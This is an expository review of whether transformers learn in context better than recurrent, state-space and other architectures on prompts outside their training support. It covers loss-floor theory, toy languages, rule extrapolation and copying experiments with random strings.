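# Do transformers learn from context outside their training data better than other architectures?

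## In-context learning, the competing architectures, and what counts as new

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. During training, an algorithm runs the network over a very large number of sequences and keeps adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity it drives down is the loss, which for a sequence of length $L$ is

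$$-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(x_\ell \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{\ell-1}).$$

Researchers also apply this recipe, or close variants of it, to data other than text, such as sequences of numbers and images paired with labels. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a sequence, called the prompt, and the model continues it.

A trained model can arrive at the right continuation in two ways. Given "The capital of France is", it has to draw on an association that training stored in the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. This is in-weights learning. Now take the prompt "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b", which Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, use to illustrate a task called associative recall. The right continuation is 3. If the experimenter pairs letters and digits afresh for every prompt, no stored pairing can help, and the model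 must use the pairs in front of it. This is in-context learning: improving at a task by using information in the prompt, with the weights fixed. (The weights still hold the general procedure of looking up an earlier pair. What they can't hold is the pair.)

The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task into the prompt and asked the model to complete one more. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch at that moment or recognises a pattern from its training. Their definition applies to a language model of any design, though *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that later formal work narrowed it to transformers. Others have widened it to cover any drop in loss as the model gets further into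 a text.

A model can often answer correctly using either the prompt or what its weights store, so a correct answer doesn't show which it used. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, separated the two with a pair of probes on images of handwritten characters. One probe uses held-out characters, which are absent from the training data, and assigns their labels at random in each prompt, so the model can get the answer only from the prompt. The other asks about a familiar character that is missing from the prompt, so the model can get the answer only from its weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses the same two probes.

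### How each architecture stores and reads the past

**Transformer.** A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token in its window. Each attention layer computes three vectors per token: a key, a value and a query. To produce its output at position $t$, the layer compares the current query with all the stored keys, converts the scores into proportions, and averages the values in those proportions:

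$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i .$$

In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call this store "eidetic" because it keeps each key and value exactly. It grows with every token, and the total computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. The formula doesn't depend on how far apart two tokens are, so most designs add positional information, such as a learned vector for each position (GPT-2) or a rotation of the queries and keys (Llama 2).

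**Recurrent network.** Here the past survives only as a state of fixed size. At each step the network combines the old state with the new token and then computes its output from the result, which *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) writes as

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(s_t, x_t).$$

A full-attention transformer fits this form only if the "state" includes its whole growing cache. The plain RNN is the simplest version. The LSTM and the GRU add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to write. Because an LSTM computes its gates from the previous state, what it stores next can depend on what it already holds. But training has to go through the sequence one token at a time, which makes poor use of graphics processors.

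**State-space model.** This modern relative of the recurrent network also has a fixed-size state, but its update is linear in that state. In the notation of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, and leaving out a term that passes the input straight through,

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + v_t B_t, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t .$$

Linearity lets the hardware process a whole training sequence in parallel. S4 was an early design of this kind. *Mamba* (2023) added a selection mechanism, whose gates make the update depend on the current token, so that a layer can keep one token and let another fade. However, *When Less Memory Helps* explains that these gates depend on the layer's input and not its state, so a model needs at least two layers before what it saves can depend on what it has already saved. RWKV, RetNet and Gated DeltaNet are closely related to Mamba, and some authors call the whole family "linear RNNs".

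Each layer of a **convolutional network** computes its outputs from a fixed number of recent tokens, using a learned filter that slides along the sequence. Stacking layers lets the whole network use tokens from further back. Lee and colleagues include two variants. The lightweight one applies the same filter at every position, whatever the tokens are. The dynamic one computes a new filter at each position from the current token alone, whereas attention weighs each earlier token by its content.

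**Set-based multilayer perceptron.** This is a baseline for regression experiments and not a language model at all. A multilayer perceptron is a plain feed-forward network with no memory. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, combine three of them, $\phi$, $\rho$ and $\psi$, to predict the label of a query $x_j$ from the examples before it:

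$$c = \frac{\phi(x_1,y_1) + \cdots + \phi(x_{j-1},y_{j-1})}{j-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_j = \psi\big(\rho(c),\, x_j\big).$$

The network encodes each example separately, averages the codes, and passes the average and the query to the last perceptron. The average doesn't depend on the order of the examples, which suits a task where that order carries no information.

A **hybrid model** mixes attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation models (*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, 2026), so the mixture is in a sense older than the transformer. Griffin and Jamba revived it in 2024. The model in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, which saves memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues calculate that at 32,000 tokens, a standard attention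 layer of that size needs 512 MiB for its cache, while one of the recurrent layers needs about 1 MiB for its state. Because a hybrid still has some attention layers, comparing it with a transformer tests only the effect of reducing attention, and a purely recurrent or state-space model is needed to test the effect of removing it.

### Out of distribution and out of support

Suppose a model trains on records of tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The support of this training distribution is the set of sequences that have non-zero probability under it, which here is every string of heads and tails. If the model is then tested on tosses of a fair coin, the test is out of distribution because the sequences come from a different source, even though any one of them could have appeared in training. A record containing a third symbol, "edge", meets the stricter condition of being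 out of support, because it is impossible under the training distribution.

The distinction matters because training corrects a model only on sequences that occur in training. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz write that performance outside the support of the training distribution depends on the "inductive biases" of the setup, meaning the architecture, the optimiser and the loss function. One architecture could therefore have an advantage there that no amount of training data would erase.

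The formal boundary of the training support is less useful than it looks when inputs are continuous numbers. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz train on inputs with ten coordinates, each drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and in their most severe test they move every centre to 4. A bell curve has nonzero density everywhere, so the test inputs are formally inside the training support. But a typical training input lies about 3 units from the origin and a typical test input about 13. No training run of practical length would include an input that far out, so the test is out of support in practice.

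An out-of-distribution test also needs a correct answer, which the shift can change. If only the distribution of inputs changes, the correct label for a given prompt stays the same. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call this covariate shift over prompts. If the experimenter adds random noise to labels that were exact in training, the best possible prediction changes from ordinary least squares, the standard best-fit line, to ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted coefficients towards zero. A model that still uses least squares, as it learned to in training, then scores worse than one that uses ridge regression.

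### Four kinds of novelty

"Unlike anything in training" covers several quite different experiments, and success in one is weak evidence about another.

Some tests keep the task the same but use new symbols or classes, such as the held-out characters in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. The labels in that experiment, 0 and 1, had still appeared in training. A new output label would be harder, because an ordinary output layer never learns to produce a token that was absent from training.

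*Inputs or coefficients outside the trained range.* Much of the controlled work uses a set-up from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), in which the prompt lists pairs $(x, f(x))$ for a hidden function $f$ and the model must predict $f$ at a new $x$. For a linear function $f(x) = w^\top x$, the experimenter can shift or stretch the inputs $x$, or draw larger coefficients $w$ than any in training. The function is still linear, as it was in training.

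*New families of function.* The same paper reports on models trained on linear functions, sparse linear functions (most coefficients zero), small neural networks and decision trees. A harder test would train a model on one family and prompt it with another. Suppose a model trained on linear functions gets a prompt built from a decision tree. With $d$ input coordinates and exact labels, some linear function will generally fit the first $d$ examples, so the prompt looks like an ordinary linear one until about example $d+1$. From then on, usually no linear function fits, and the prompt is outside the support of the training distribution.

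A prompt longer than any in training is outside the support of the training distribution, even when each example in it is ordinary. Lee and colleagues train on prompts of 32 examples and test on prompts of up to 1,024. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) goes from at most 50 in training to 100 in testing, and separates this test from its tests of shifted inputs and noisy labels. The separation is good practice, since a model may fail on a long prompt because it mishandles positions, which has little to do with whether it can learn a new task.

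### What a fair comparison needs

Models described as "matched" in size are often only approximately so. Chan and colleagues describe their recurrent models as matched to the transformer in number of parameters (the individual weights), but their 12-layer transformer has 831,479 and their 12-layer LSTM 627,959, so the transformer is about a third larger. The gap was wider in Lee and colleagues' first round, in which the largest RetNet had 530,000 parameters and the largest GRU only 200,000. They added 81 training runs for each of the smaller architectures, at about 500,000 parameters. Matching parameter counts still doesn't equalize memory, because a transformer's cache grows with the prompt and a recurrent state doesn't, so no choice of layer width will make them equal at every prompt length.

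Comparisons also depend on the search for good training settings, or hyperparameters. The most important is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, report from more than 3,000 runs that the recurrent models they tested train well only within a narrow band of learning rates, while transformers tolerate a wide one. A coarse search can miss the narrow band, and the experimenter then mistakes the effect of a bad setting for a limit of the architecture. Testing every architecture at the same few learning rates therefore favours the transformer. A fair search has to be fine enough for the model that is most sensitive to its settings.

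Lee and colleagues made 243 runs per architecture in their main sweep, covering three tasks, three levels of difficulty, three learning rates, three depths and three random starting points, and reported both the best run and the average. The best run shows that an architecture can do the task, but comparing best runs favors whichever architecture had the most attempts. The average gives some idea of how often ordinary training will succeed, which matters more to anyone who has to choose an architecture and train it once.

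This approach is hard to apply to large pretrained models, because training a model with billions of parameters 243 times is impractical. Researchers can instead compare two models that differ in little except the layers under study. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compare Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which have 6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters and closely matched data, tokenizer and training recipe. They give less weight to a similar pair from Nvidia, whose models also differ in normalisation, positional encoding, attention configuration and activation functions, any of which might explain a difference in behaviour.

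### The question as it stood in 2025

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) analysed only prompts from the training distribution and left the test of out-of-support generalisation to future work. They interpreted the 2022 experiment by Chan and colleagues as evidence that transformers may do significantly better than other common architectures out of distribution, and suggested the induction head as a mechanism. This attention circuit completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B] by finding the earlier A and copying whatever followed it. Because it copies from the prompt, it should in principle work even for a pair that could never have occurred in training. (Riechers and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. More strictly, a skip-trigram is a rule stored in the weights: if X appeared earlier and the current token is Y, raise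 the probability of Z. Such a rule would not help with a new pair.)

The conjecture was reasonable, but the evidence for it was narrow. The 2022 experiment compared transformers with two older recurrent designs, the plain RNN and the LSTM, and tested one kind of novelty, new classes with familiar labels. It did not include state-space models, convolutional networks or hybrids. A circuit that copies tokens also would not obviously help with a regression problem whose inputs lie outside the trained range, or with a prompt thirty times longer than any in training.

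## What training determines, and what it leaves open

The main result of Riechers and colleagues, unlike their conjecture about transformers, applies to any architecture. They show that a network that predicts the next token well enough must learn in context, at least on sequences from the training distribution. For many prompts, the training data therefore already determine what a good model predicts, whatever its architecture, which leaves fewer prompts on which good models with different architectures could differ.

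### A floor under the loss at every position

Suppose the training sequences come from a distribution $Q$, and write $P$ for the model's probabilities. The expected loss is a sum with one term per position:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell, \qquad c_\ell = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log P(x_\ell \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{\ell-1})\big].$$

Each term has a floor that depends only on the data:

$$c_\ell \;\ge\; h_\ell = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log Q(x_\ell \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{\ell-1})\big].$$

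The entropy $h_\ell$ measures how uncertain the next token remains given $Q$ and all the tokens before position $\ell$. The loss term at position $\ell$ can't go below this floor, and a model reaches it only if its probabilities equal the true ones after every context that can occur there. Since each term has its own floor, a model with the lowest possible total loss reaches the floor at every position.

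The floor never rises with context if the source is stationary, meaning its statistics don't depend on position. Predicting the ninth token from all eight before it is, on average, at least as easy as predicting it from the last seven. Because the source is stationary, predicting it from the last seven is exactly as hard as predicting the eighth token from the seven before that. So $h_9 \le h_8$, and the same argument works at every position. If a model has reached the floor, its loss therefore falls or stays level as the sequence goes on. Riechers and colleagues call this fall in-context learning, which is the widest sense of the term.

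How far the lowest achievable loss falls as context grows depends on the data. For tosses of one biased coin it doesn't fall at all, because a perfect model learns nothing from its context. If each token depends only on the one before, it drops once and then stays flat. A long decline can arise when every sequence has its own hidden source, as when someone draws a new coin from a bag of differently biased coins for each sequence of a hundred tosses. Ordinary text resembles this last case, since author, genre and subject stay much the same within a document but change between documents. For a bag containing every possible bias in equal proportion, Riechers and colleagues derive that after $\ell$ tosses the lowest achievable loss is on average about $1/(2\ell)$ above its final level, in natural-log units.

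None of this guarantees that a given network will get near the floor. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, say that the network must be expressive enough and its training must converge. They cite earlier experiments in which both LSTMs and transformers met these conditions on simple sources. On other data, the architectures differ even within the training distribution. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn state-tracking tasks (keeping track of something that changes) fairly efficiently at one fixed length, but need far more data to learn several lengths at once, even when tested only on those lengths. Small details also matter. The transformers of Riechers and colleagues could not fit the first few coin tosses, even roughly, until every sequence began with a special start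 token.

### A fair coin after training on two biased ones

Take a bag with two kinds of coin, equally common. One lands heads with probability 1/4, the other with probability 3/4. A model trains on records from this bag, one coin per record. After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, the odds that the coin is the heads-heavy one are

$$\frac{(3/4)^k\,(1/4)^{n-k}}{(1/4)^k\,(3/4)^{n-k}} = 3^{\,2k-n}.$$

Three heads in four tosses give odds of $3^2$, or 9 to 1, that the coin is the heads-heavy one. That coin then has probability 0.9, so the best prediction for the probability of heads on the next toss is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$.

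A test on a fair coin is again out of distribution but within the support, so the loss has a unique best prediction after three heads in four flips. That prediction is 0.70 for a transformer, a GRU or a state-space model. A model that has fitted its training data perfectly will give this answer, even though the true probability is 0.5.

The model's predictions get worse as it sees more tosses. Before the first toss it predicts 1/2, by symmetry, which is exactly right for a fair coin. But the difference between the number of heads and tails in a fair record drifts away from zero, and a difference of four is enough to give odds of 81 to 1 in favor of one of the two coins the model was trained on. For most of a long record, the model puts nearly all its weight on one of those coins and predicts something close to 3/4 or 1/4. Its average loss rises from 1 bit per toss to about 1.21 and stays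 there.

Riechers and colleagues ran a related experiment. They trained transformers on an odd number of coins with evenly spaced biases and tested them on the fair one. With three coins, the heads probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the bag is the one above plus a fair coin. The loss rose at first, because any early run of tosses looks like evidence of bias, and then fell as the model saw more tosses, close to the curve they had calculated. Whether a model recovers on a fair coin therefore depends on which coins it was trained on.

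Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, checked how closely a trained network follows the ideal predictor. They trained a two-layer transformer on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and over 256 predictions its total loss exceeded the ideal predictor's by 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. They also tested a source that was missing from training. Each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of coordinates, which evolved independently in training. In the test they scrambled the labels, which broke the independence without making any sequence impossible. For one setting, they calculated from the training family alone that the ideal predictor should be left with an extra loss of 2.237 bits per token. Even after a 1,024-token prompt, the measured extra loss was still 2.299 bits per token for the ideal predictor and 2.309 for the transformer.

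When the test is within the support of the training distribution, two architectures can therefore differ only if at least one falls short of the training optimum, and falling short may improve its test performance. For example, a model that had learned nothing and always predicted 1/2 would beat every well-trained model on the fair coin.

The argument has a practical gap, though, because some sequences are possible in training but hardly ever occur. A record of 100 tosses with exactly 50 heads turns up about once in 22 million records from the two-coin bag, and about once in 13 from a fair coin, so training barely constrains the model's predictions on such records. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this gap, using a training distribution (a mixture of hidden Markov models) for which earlier work had proved that an exact predictor learns in context.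 They show that a predictor can have a loss arbitrarily close to the exact predictor's and still give the wrong answer to sufficiently long prompts of examples. Their construction changes the exact predictor only by swapping the two most probable answers on a few very rare sequences. This is an existence proof, and we should not expect ordinary training to produce such a predictor. But it means that low loss implies in-context learning only on average over the training distribution, not for every prompt. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz chose their test distributions for a similar reason, since differences between models that minimise the loss show up when the test puts much more weight on inputs that were very rare in training.

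### Prompts to which the loss is indifferent

Outside the support the loss has no best answer at all. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz state the matter as a lemma for regression. Let $p_j$ be a prompt that ends with the $j$-th query, $y_j$ the correct label and $M$ the model. If $M^*$ minimises the expected squared error, then

$$M^*(p_j) = \mathbb{E}[y_j \mid p_j] \quad \text{almost everywhere on the support of } p_j .$$

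The proof splits the expected error at query $j$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M(p_j) - \mathbb{E}[y_j \mid p_j])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_j \mid p_j)\big].$$

The second part is the noise in the labels, which no model can change. The first part is zero only if the model outputs the conditional average "almost everywhere", meaning on all prompts except perhaps a set with total probability zero. The same holds for the loss that language models use, with the true next-token probabilities in place of the average.

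A prompt outside the support contributes nothing to either part of the loss, so the model can output anything there without changing the loss. With tokens, this is because the true probability of a continuation is the probability of the prompt and continuation together divided by the probability of the prompt, which is zero divided by zero for an impossible prompt.

In an appendix, Riechers and colleagues ask what low loss on $Q$ implies about a network's loss on another process $Q'$. They find only a lower limit, the entropy of $Q'$, which a network reaches if it happens to continue unfamiliar contexts exactly as $Q'$ does. There is no upper limit, because the network could also give the true token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. For the fair coin, by contrast, a perfectly trained model can't stay near the lower limit of 1 bit per toss, because training on the two biased coins already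 fixes its predictions, which give a loss of about 1.21 bits per toss.

### Mr. Wonka, Mr. Dursley and Mr. Bucket

Riechers and colleagues use a toy language to illustrate how training leaves a model's behavior open on texts that cannot occur in the training data. Each training text consists of filler words with one name scattered among them, always "Mr. Wonka" in half the texts and always "Mr. Dursley" in the other half. The first time a model reaches "Mr." in a text, it can only guess which name follows, but after that it should know.

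Here are two predictors that do this perfectly. The lookup predictor stores two rules (skip-trigrams) in its weights: follow "Mr." with "Wonka" if "Wonka" has appeared, and with "Dursley" if "Dursley" has appeared. The copying predictor finds an earlier "Mr." and repeats whatever came next, as an induction head would, without storing any names for this purpose. Both split their guess evenly when no name has appeared. The two give identical probabilities on every text that training can produce, so their losses are identical.

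Now suppose both predictors are given a text about Mr. Bucket. To keep the test fair, suppose also that "Bucket" occurred in training, for instance in "Charlie Bucket", but never after "Mr.". At the second "Mr.", the copying predictor continues with "Bucket". The lookup predictor finds neither Wonka nor Dursley in the text, so it again splits its guess between them. No amount of further training text would have distinguished the two predictors, because none of it would have contained a Mr. Bucket.

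Many other predictors are possible. One might answer "Wonka" whenever it sees a name that wasn't in its training data. A predictor that copies could copy the name after the first "Mr." or the name after the most recent one. Each training text contains only one name, so these two copying rules give the same answer throughout training but different answers on a text that mentions both men.

### What the Wonka–Dursley experiment can show

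Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer and a small recurrent network on this language. The transformer had two layers and used vectors of 16 numbers. The recurrent network had two GRU layers, each with a state of 16 numbers. They trained both for 1,000 steps, using 512 sequences of 100 tokens at each step.

The two networks ended with nearly the same loss at every position. In both, the loss on a name was high at its first appearance and low afterwards. Both also had a sudden drop in loss during training. Earlier work on transformers had linked such a drop to the formation of induction heads, but a GRU can't contain induction heads because it has no attention. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that a network has formed them.

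The experiment is good evidence for the main theorem, since two quite different designs trained on the same data reached about the same in-context loss. It provides no evidence about new names, and better training or larger networks wouldn't change that. Every text used to measure the loss contained Wonka or Dursley, and on those texts a network that looks up a stored rule scores the same as one that copies the name from context. The transformer might have learned the two stored rules, which are enough for the task. The GRU might have learned to copy, by writing whichever token followed "Mr." into its state and reading it out later. Testing this would require prompting both networks with a new name, such as Mr. Bucket, or examining their internals.

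### Inductive bias decides the rest

When many predictors have the same loss, the inductive bias of the whole set-up determines which one training finds. The architecture is one part of that set-up. Two experiments on artificial languages show how much this bias can affect the result.

Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: they have equally many a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still make the counts match by adding "bb". Over 20 runs, transformers with ordinary training did so for 43.7 percent of such prompts. Two other transformers had an extra training term, which used helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. Both reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they behaved very differently on prompts that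 break the second rule. So even within one architecture, loss on the training distribution doesn't determine how a model behaves on such prompts.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) then varied the architecture. It used six languages, each defined by two rules, and prompts that break one rule but can still be completed in line with the other. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model completed in line with the unbroken rule and, in brackets, how often it followed that rule on ordinary prompts. The xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM.

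| Language | Chance on impossible prompts | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 50 | 86 (93) | 68 (74) | 59 (63) | 45 (39) |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 50 | 100 (100) | 100 (83) | 96 (90) | 7 (16) |
| a's, then equally many b's | 15 | 38 (100) | 44 (100) | 30 (100) | 66 (100) |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested | 13 | 54 (96) | 69 (71) | 64 (70) | 98 (97) |
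| Equally many a's, b's and c's, in order | 0.3 | 7 (100) | 12 (100) | 10 (100) | 19 (100) |
| Two kinds of bracket, paired but not nested | 13 | 100 (98) | 77 (79) | 68 (75) | 98 (100) |

Within each language, the four models had similar test losses. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that no architecture wins overall, and the table as it stands supports this. But in the two rows where the transformer does badly, it already breaks the rule on ordinary prompts, probably because it struggles to track whether a count is odd or even. Those two results therefore aren't failures of extrapolation. In the other four rows, the transformer fits the training language almost perfectly. It leads in three of them and comes within two points of the LSTM in the fourth. In the languages of equal counts, its test loss is slightly higher than its rivals', so better extrapolation there did not come with a better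 fit to the training language.

I would put limited weight on this as evidence about in-context learning, however.

The models learned the surviving rule in training and stored it in their weights, so they learned nothing new from the prompt. Results also vary widely between runs, and the transformer's 66 percent has a standard deviation of 16 points over five runs. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy each model reached.

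Theories of prompting run into the same freedom and have to fill it with an assumption. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, study instructions that never accompanied the intended task in training, such as "revert" used to mean "reply". They first suppose that the ideal predictor extends smoothly from familiar instructions to the strange one, and say openly that the training distribution doesn't determine this extension. Given $N$ worked examples, they then bound the model's error by

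$$\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon .$$

The first term shrinks quickly with more examples. The second, the distance between the real network and the assumed extension, may not shrink. The result also requires the task to have nonzero probability in training. Otherwise, the ideal predictor gives it zero weight after any number of examples, just as it does a fair coin when the bag contains none.

Mészáros and colleagues ask instead what a model *should* do with an impossible prompt, and propose that it should follow the simplest explanation of its training data. They weight each candidate predictor by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Such starting weights normally matter less as data accumulate, but training data can't change the relative weight of two predictors that agree on all of it. By this standard, copying is only slightly better than lookup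 when there are two names to store. With ten thousand names, the lookup table becomes very long while the copying rule stays as short as before, so "Mr. Bucket" is a much better answer.

No computer can calculate $K$ in general, and real networks don't minimise it. How simple a rule is for a network depends on what the network's parts compute easily. Feder and Urbanke therefore treat an architecture with random weights as a prior over predictors. A rule that is simple to implement with attention may be much more complex to implement in a network that has to store everything it keeps from the context in a fixed-size state.

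## Full access to the prompt against a fixed-size memory

The less of a prompt a model's weights can predict, the more of it the model has to store. Suppose a recurrent network has to repeat a passage after reading it once. If the passage is a famous speech that occurred thousands of times in training, the state needs to store little more than which speech it is, because the weights can produce the words. If the passage is unfamiliar but ordinary prose, the weights still narrow down each next word, and the state only has to store enough to choose among the remaining options. If the passage is a string of random symbols, the weights don't help, so the state has to store everything. New content lies somewhere between ordinary prose and random symbols, so a limit on memory matters more for it than for familiar text.

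### Copying a random string

A string of 100 random symbols from an alphabet of 32 takes 500 bits, since each symbol takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, and there are $2^{500}$ equally likely strings. After a recurrent or state-space model has read the string, its output depends only on its state. If two strings leave it in the same state, it gives the same copy for both, and at least one copy is wrong. A state of 490 bits has $2^{490}$ possible values, so the model can correctly copy at most one string in 1,024.

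Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this count into a theorem. For an alphabet of $D$ symbols, a string of length $L$ and a state with $|S|$ possible values,

$$P(\text{wrong copy}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^{L}} .$$

The theorem holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token, so a bigger network with the same state size has the same limit.

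A transformer also has to store the 500 bits, but its cache grows with the string, so it always has room. It still has to keep track of its place in the string. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds the last $n$ symbols of its output in the original string and writes the symbol that follows them there. This fails only if some run of $n$ symbols occurs twice, which for random strings has a probability below $L^2 D^{-n}$. For the string of 100 symbols, that bound is just under 1 percent with $n = 4$ and about 0.03 percent with $n = 5$. The width of the network has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

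### Models that fail with room to spare

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters, along with a 40-million-parameter LSTM, the largest they could get to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned the task. Every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters. As the test strings grew longer than that, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually, at a rate that depended on their positional encoding.

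The theorem can't explain that drop. A hundred random letters take 470 bits, which fit into fifteen 32-bit numbers. The 24-layer Mamba in this kind of experiment has a width of 1,024 and keeps several numbers per unit of width in every layer, so its state could hold the string many times over. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers have room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but they acknowledge that a model that could store its context may not learn to do so.

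Two replies traced much of the failure to training. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, noticed that when a Mamba failed to copy, its layers mostly used recent tokens. They changed only the starting weights, so that the state initially kept almost everything and each token tended to retrieve similar earlier tokens. With these weights, Mamba-2 (Mamba's successor) copied about as well with a state size of 32 as it otherwise did with 512. It could also learn to copy strings of around 4,000 symbols, whereas with the usual starting weights it had trouble with 1,000. It still generalised well only to about twice the training length.

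Okpekpe and Orvieto compared two Mamba models of 150 million parameters on the same copying task, after tuning the learning rate. The model with 24 layers of width 1,024 copied 16 percent of strings correctly, while the one with 12 layers of width 1,408 copied all of them. If both kept the same number of state entries per unit of width, the 24-layer model had the larger total state, so total capacity can't explain why it did worse.

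The order of the prompt can affect how much memory a task needs. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short key in a sequence and output what followed it. When the key comes at the end, a model must store the whole sequence, because any part of it might be needed. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on this version when sequences were longer than the 30 tokens used in training. When the key comes at the start, a model can look for it while reading the sequence and discard the rest. In this version, both architectures generalised perfectly to longer sequences and did better than two of the transformer variants.

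Jelassi and colleagues also compared two families of language models already trained on ordinary text, Pythia (transformers) and Mamba, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest Pythia copied passages of natural text better than the largest Mamba, although Mamba was slightly better at predicting text in general. Shuffling the words reduced copying accuracy in both families, but more in Mamba, and the largest Mamba copied no shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly. This would be expected if Mamba relies on compressing the text, but the test doesn't isolate compression, because shuffled text is also unlike anything in either family's training data.

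In another test, the prompt was a made-up phone book and the model had to give one person's number. With about 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model (both families date from 2023). Seventy random ten-digit numbers take about 2,300 bits, so even with the names added, the phone book was again far smaller than what Mamba's state could hold. The result is therefore better evidence of what Mamba had learned to keep than of how much its state can store.

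### Keeping an estimate and finding an item

Copying is an extreme test, because the model has to give back everything it has read. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, study a regression task that uses memory in several ways. Each sequence has a hidden vector $\theta$ of $p$ coefficients. At every step the model receives a new input $x_s$ and a label

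$$y_s = x_{\rho(s)}^\top \theta + \text{noise},$$

where the rule $\rho$ determines which input the label belongs to. If $\rho(s) = s$, each label belongs to the input beside it, and the task is ordinary linear regression. If $\rho(s) = s-K$, each label arrives $K$ steps late. In the last version every input carries one of $R$ keys, and a label belongs to the previous input with the same key. A model may therefore have to match labels to inputs, maintain an estimate of $\theta$, and find the earlier input to which that estimate applies.

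The measure is cumulative regret. If $g_t$ is the model's prediction at step $t$ and $g_t^*$ the ideal prediction from the same history, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[(g_t - g_t^*)^2\big].$$

The model's average excess error per step shrinks towards zero if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but not if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

**Maintaining an estimate.** When labels sit beside their inputs, only the estimate matters. Arda and colleagues first simplify both architectures, comparing one layer of attention without the softmax (the exponential weighting in the attention formula) with one state-space layer with fixed decay rates. Both can weight a past example only by how long ago it occurred. Under this restriction, regret can't be lower than $\zeta\sqrt{T}$ to leading order, where $\zeta$ depends on the noise and on how the inputs and coefficients vary. The state-space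 layer reaches this minimum by discounting old examples exponentially. Attention weights everything in its window equally, and even with the best window its regret is at least $2/\sqrt{3}$ times the minimum, about 15 percent higher.

Practical models avoid the restriction through normalisation and extra layers, so the 15 percent matters little in itself, but it does predict what they learn most easily. Arda and colleagues trained a one-layer LLaMA-type transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 to estimate a quantity from noisy readings. When the quantity was constant, so that a plain average was best, Mamba-2's error was 1.9 times the transformer's. When it drifted, so that recent readings needed more weight, the transformer's error was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. In each case, starting the weaker model from weights that favoured the right solution removed well over half of its error. So each architecture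 can represent both solutions, but its inductive bias makes one of them easier to learn.

When labels arrive $K$ steps late, a state-space layer can use a convolution to pair each label with its input by position, and store the estimate in its state. The convolution has to span $K+1$ tokens, and the state needs only $p$ numbers. Attention uses its window for both jobs. For a fixed number of layers, the window has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ to achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, however wide the layers are. The state-space model therefore reaches the same rate with less memory when $K$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$.

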